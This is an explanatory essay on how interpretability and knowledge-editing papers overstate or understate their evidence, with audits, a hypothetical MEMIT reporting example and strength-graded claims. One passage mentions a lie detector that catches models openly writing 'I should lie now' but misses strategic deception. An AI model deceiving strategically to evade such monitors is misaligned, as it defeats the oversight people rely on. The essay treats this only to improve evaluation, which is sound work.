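Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models to see how often wording exceeds evidence. They assigned each claim two levels, one for what its method could establish and one for what its wording implied. They counted "predicts" as a claim about association, "mediates" as a claim about intervention, and "encodes", "stores" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording that could be read as stronger than the method allowed. The gap was two levels in 23 of these, as when researchers train a classifier on activations and conclude that the model "encodes" a concept. The problem was as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so lack of space does not explain it.

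One paper that used causal tracing and weight editing says that parts of the model "store" facts, which goes beyond what either method shows. Elsewhere it uses "mediates", which fits the evidence.

The 95% interval for the audit's main result is 44% to 63%, after accounting for papers that contributed several claims. The result also depends on which verbs are assigned to which level. "Encodes" is listed as a counterfactual claim in the audit's codebook but as an association in a checklist at the end of the same paper. Many researchers use the word to mean only that a classifier can extract the information. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims that exceeded their evidence only because of conventional wording like this, the rate fell to 47%. They also gave "may encode" the same level as "encodes", so a cautious author could still count as overstating the evidence.

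The use of language models to classify adds another uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main classifications with human oversight. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then repeated the task with fixed instructions. Their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, a wider range than the reported interval. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 53.5% to 41.9% in the repeat.

Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the wording, below their preset threshold of 0.6. All seven models chose the same level for the wording of 34% of claims. Even where the models agreed, they may have done so because they were trained on similar text. The papers were not a random sample, so "about half" roughly describes these papers under one codebook. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing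 that figure as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

Claims can also change when other authors cite them. Joshi and colleagues cite Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues for the claim that edits revert on paraphrases, but the CounterFact+ test in that paper measured damage to neighbouring facts.

Lin and Liu checked whether papers stated their assumptions, rather than whether they used strong verbs. They chose ten papers to cover four kinds of interpretability research, and a single coder read them. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed such assumptions in part. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and another three did so partially. Makelov and colleagues' paper on subspace patching was one of the two that clearly separated them. Because the ten papers were chosen deliberately,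 they can't be used to estimate a rate for the field. Even if they had been a random sample, finding no such section would be compatible with up to 26% of papers having one.

In a second audit of 30 papers, the coders again recorded no dedicated section. They worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which cannot show whether the main text has such a section, so the result adds almost nothing to the first audit on this point. It is better evidence that abstracts rarely state the assumptions behind their claims.

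Two people independently coded how far each of these papers disclosed its assumptions. They agreed in 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu interpret the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. Unclear coding categories, or abstracts with too little information to judge, would have produced the same disagreement.

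### Is success on a practical task enough?

Some researchers think that detailed claims about mechanisms are often unnecessary. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now recommend choosing a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the researchers they had made progress towards that goal.

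Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features that people may be able to interpret. The team worked on this technique for much of 2024 and improved how accurately the features reconstructed the activations, but could not tell what a better score meant. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar kinds of data better, but the tests showed that this was mostly false.

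This approach suits many uses of knowledge editing. A company may want its model to give customers the correct name of a new prime minister. If the edited model does this reliably and its other answers are as good as before, the company doesn't need to know whether the old name is still stored in the weights.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside the task. Otherwise, a model could pass for reasons that don't apply in real use. The history of editing supports this concern, because efficacy scored with teacher forcing, a proxy for usefulness, fell by more than half when Yang and colleagues scored the same edits more realistically.

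Nanda and colleagues accept much of this point. They warn that optimising too hard for a proxy can defeat its purpose. For instance, a lie detector could pass a test by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now", but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the real goal, and to test on other kinds of data.

Both sides therefore want evidence from beyond the original task, but Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to rule out other internal explanations for the success. The company doesn't need to do this if it can test the edit on a random sample of its customers' questions, because the results support a conclusion about similar future questions whatever happens inside the model. The stricter requirement makes sense when no such sample exists. For example, if an edit is supposed to hide dangerous information, people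 will search for untested prompts, so a high score on known prompts is weak evidence that the information will stay hidden.

### What a report should state

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Readers can spot such differences much sooner if papers report their methods in enough detail.

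In a hypothetical study, researchers use MEMIT to change the mother tongue that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives for five well-known people, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. They test 20 rewordings of the question for each person. The model gives the new answer every time for four people and 10 times out of 20 for the fifth, or 90 times out of 100 overall. The researchers write that the edits "rewrote the model's knowledge". The table lists what they should also report.

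| What to state | In this study |
|---|---|
| Population of subjects, and how the researchers drew them | Well-known people; the researchers picked five by hand |
| Number of independent units | 5 people, not 100 prompts |
| Models | One, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Scoring rule | The model writes its own answer, which must name the new language and not the old one |
| Baselines | The unedited model passed on 2 of 100 prompts; the researchers tried no other editor |
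| What they tuned, and on what | They tried three learning rates on these five people and kept the best |
| Interval | 62% to 100%, from the five people's averages |
| Tests not run | Questions that depend on the new fact, neighbouring facts, other relations, attempts to recover the old answer |
| Rival explanation left open | The old association survives, and the edit outweighs it |

Treating the 100 answers as independent would give an interval of 84% to 96%. The five subjects' averages have a standard error of 10 percentage points, which gives an interval of 62% to 118% with the multiplier for five subjects. An upper limit above 100% suggests that this method works poorly with so few people, so the paper should also print all five scores.

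The 90% is accurate for these five people but probably somewhat too high as a prediction for others, because the researchers kept the best of three learning rates.

Lan and colleagues recommend further checks, including reporting negative cases, testing on different kinds of data and running the method on a null baseline, where it should find nothing. A suitable null baseline for this study would be an equally large edit about an unrelated person. If that edit also led the model to give the new languages for the five people, the scores would reflect a general disturbance rather than what the edits were meant to teach.

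Lin and Liu's proposal mainly concerns the last row of the table. They want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the basis for it, and number its assumptions in the main text. Authors should test each core assumption, show how sensitive the result is to it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also explain how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed. In the MEMIT study, the claim that the edits removed the old fact assumes that no other part of the model can still supply it. If that assumption failed, the evidence would show only that the edits changed the model's answers.

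Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become empty formalities. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is, and they want guidelines to set minimum requirements without certifying that a study is correct. Completing every row of the table would not fix a sample of five hand-picked people, but it would let readers see that the sample is unrepresentative.

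### One claim at four strengths

"Rewrote the model's knowledge" could mean several things. The table lists four more precise versions, from weakest to strongest, and the evidence each one needs beyond what the versions above it need.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| After editing, the model named the new mother tongue in 90 of 100 answers about five people, compared with 2 before | The existing results |
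| In this model, edits to the mother tongues of well-known people carry over to about 90% of the rewordings we tested | A similar result for a random sample of well-known people, with the settings chosen on different people |
| The model also uses the new mother tongue to answer questions that depend on it | Success on such questions, compared with the unedited model's success on the same questions about the old fact |
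| The edits removed the old association, as far as our methods can detect | Failure to recover the old answer, using methods that succeed when the old association is still there |

To make the claim about well-known people in general, the researchers need to draw a random sample from a list of such people. If results vary as much between people as they did among the original five, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, a sample of 120 would give a margin of error of about 4 points. Testing 5 rewordings per person instead of 20 would increase the margin only from about 4.0 to 4.3 points, so the researchers should test more people rather than more rewordings. A claim about birthplaces or other models would need samples of those too.

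To test the claim about dependent questions, the researchers could ask the model which language each person spoke as a small child. If the unedited model answers 80% of these questions correctly for the old mother tongue, about 80% is a reasonable target for the new one. The researchers should also report whether the model could write out its reasoning.

Removal is the hardest of the four to establish. The researchers would have to try several ways of recovering the old answer and check each one on a control model that never learned the old fact. Training such a control for Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be extremely expensive, so they would probably have to use small models trained on invented facts. Their claim would then apply to those small models, and extending it to Llama would require a further argument.

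The researchers could also test for removal using only the original five people. This would support a claim about what happened inside the model for those five, but not a general claim about MEMIT.

Researchers could say that an edit "rewrote" a fact if they defined the word. For example, they could define it to mean that the model uses the new answer wherever it used the old one, and that no tested method recovers the old answer. Readers could then check each part of the definition against the experiments.

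### Claiming too little

Authors can also understate what they have found. "Our results tentatively suggest that editing may influence the model's answers" would be too weak for the MEMIT study. The researchers changed the weights and used the same prompts before and after, and the number of new answers rose from 2 to 90, so the edits clearly changed the model's answers for these five people. Likewise, researchers who get one repeatable success on a related question should say plainly that an edit can carry over.

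When a verb is too strong for the evidence, it is clearer to state the tested result without a hedge and then name the explanation that remains open. Adding "may" does not fix the verb, because a sentence such as "The edits may have overwritten the model's knowledge" is still about something the study did not test and omits the result it did obtain.

Negative results need the same care, and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) gives reasons for caution when reporting how language systems fail. Concluding from GPT-J's poor MQuAKE scores that models cannot reason with edited facts would mean generalising from one older model and one way of asking. The newer chat models that Ye and colleagues tested could often use such facts when they wrote out their reasoning. A report of failure should therefore name its subjects, models, scoring rule and baselines, just as a report of success should.

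Understatement can be dangerous when a finding concerns a risk. Suppose researchers show that a single edit makes a medical chatbot recommend an unsafe dose of one drug, but that they can still recover the correct dose from its weights. Calling the edit superficial would accurately describe what the model stores, but a patient who asks the chatbot about the drug would still get the unsafe dose. The paper should therefore report how often the chatbot recommends the unsafe dose as prominently as it reports that the correct dose can be recovered.
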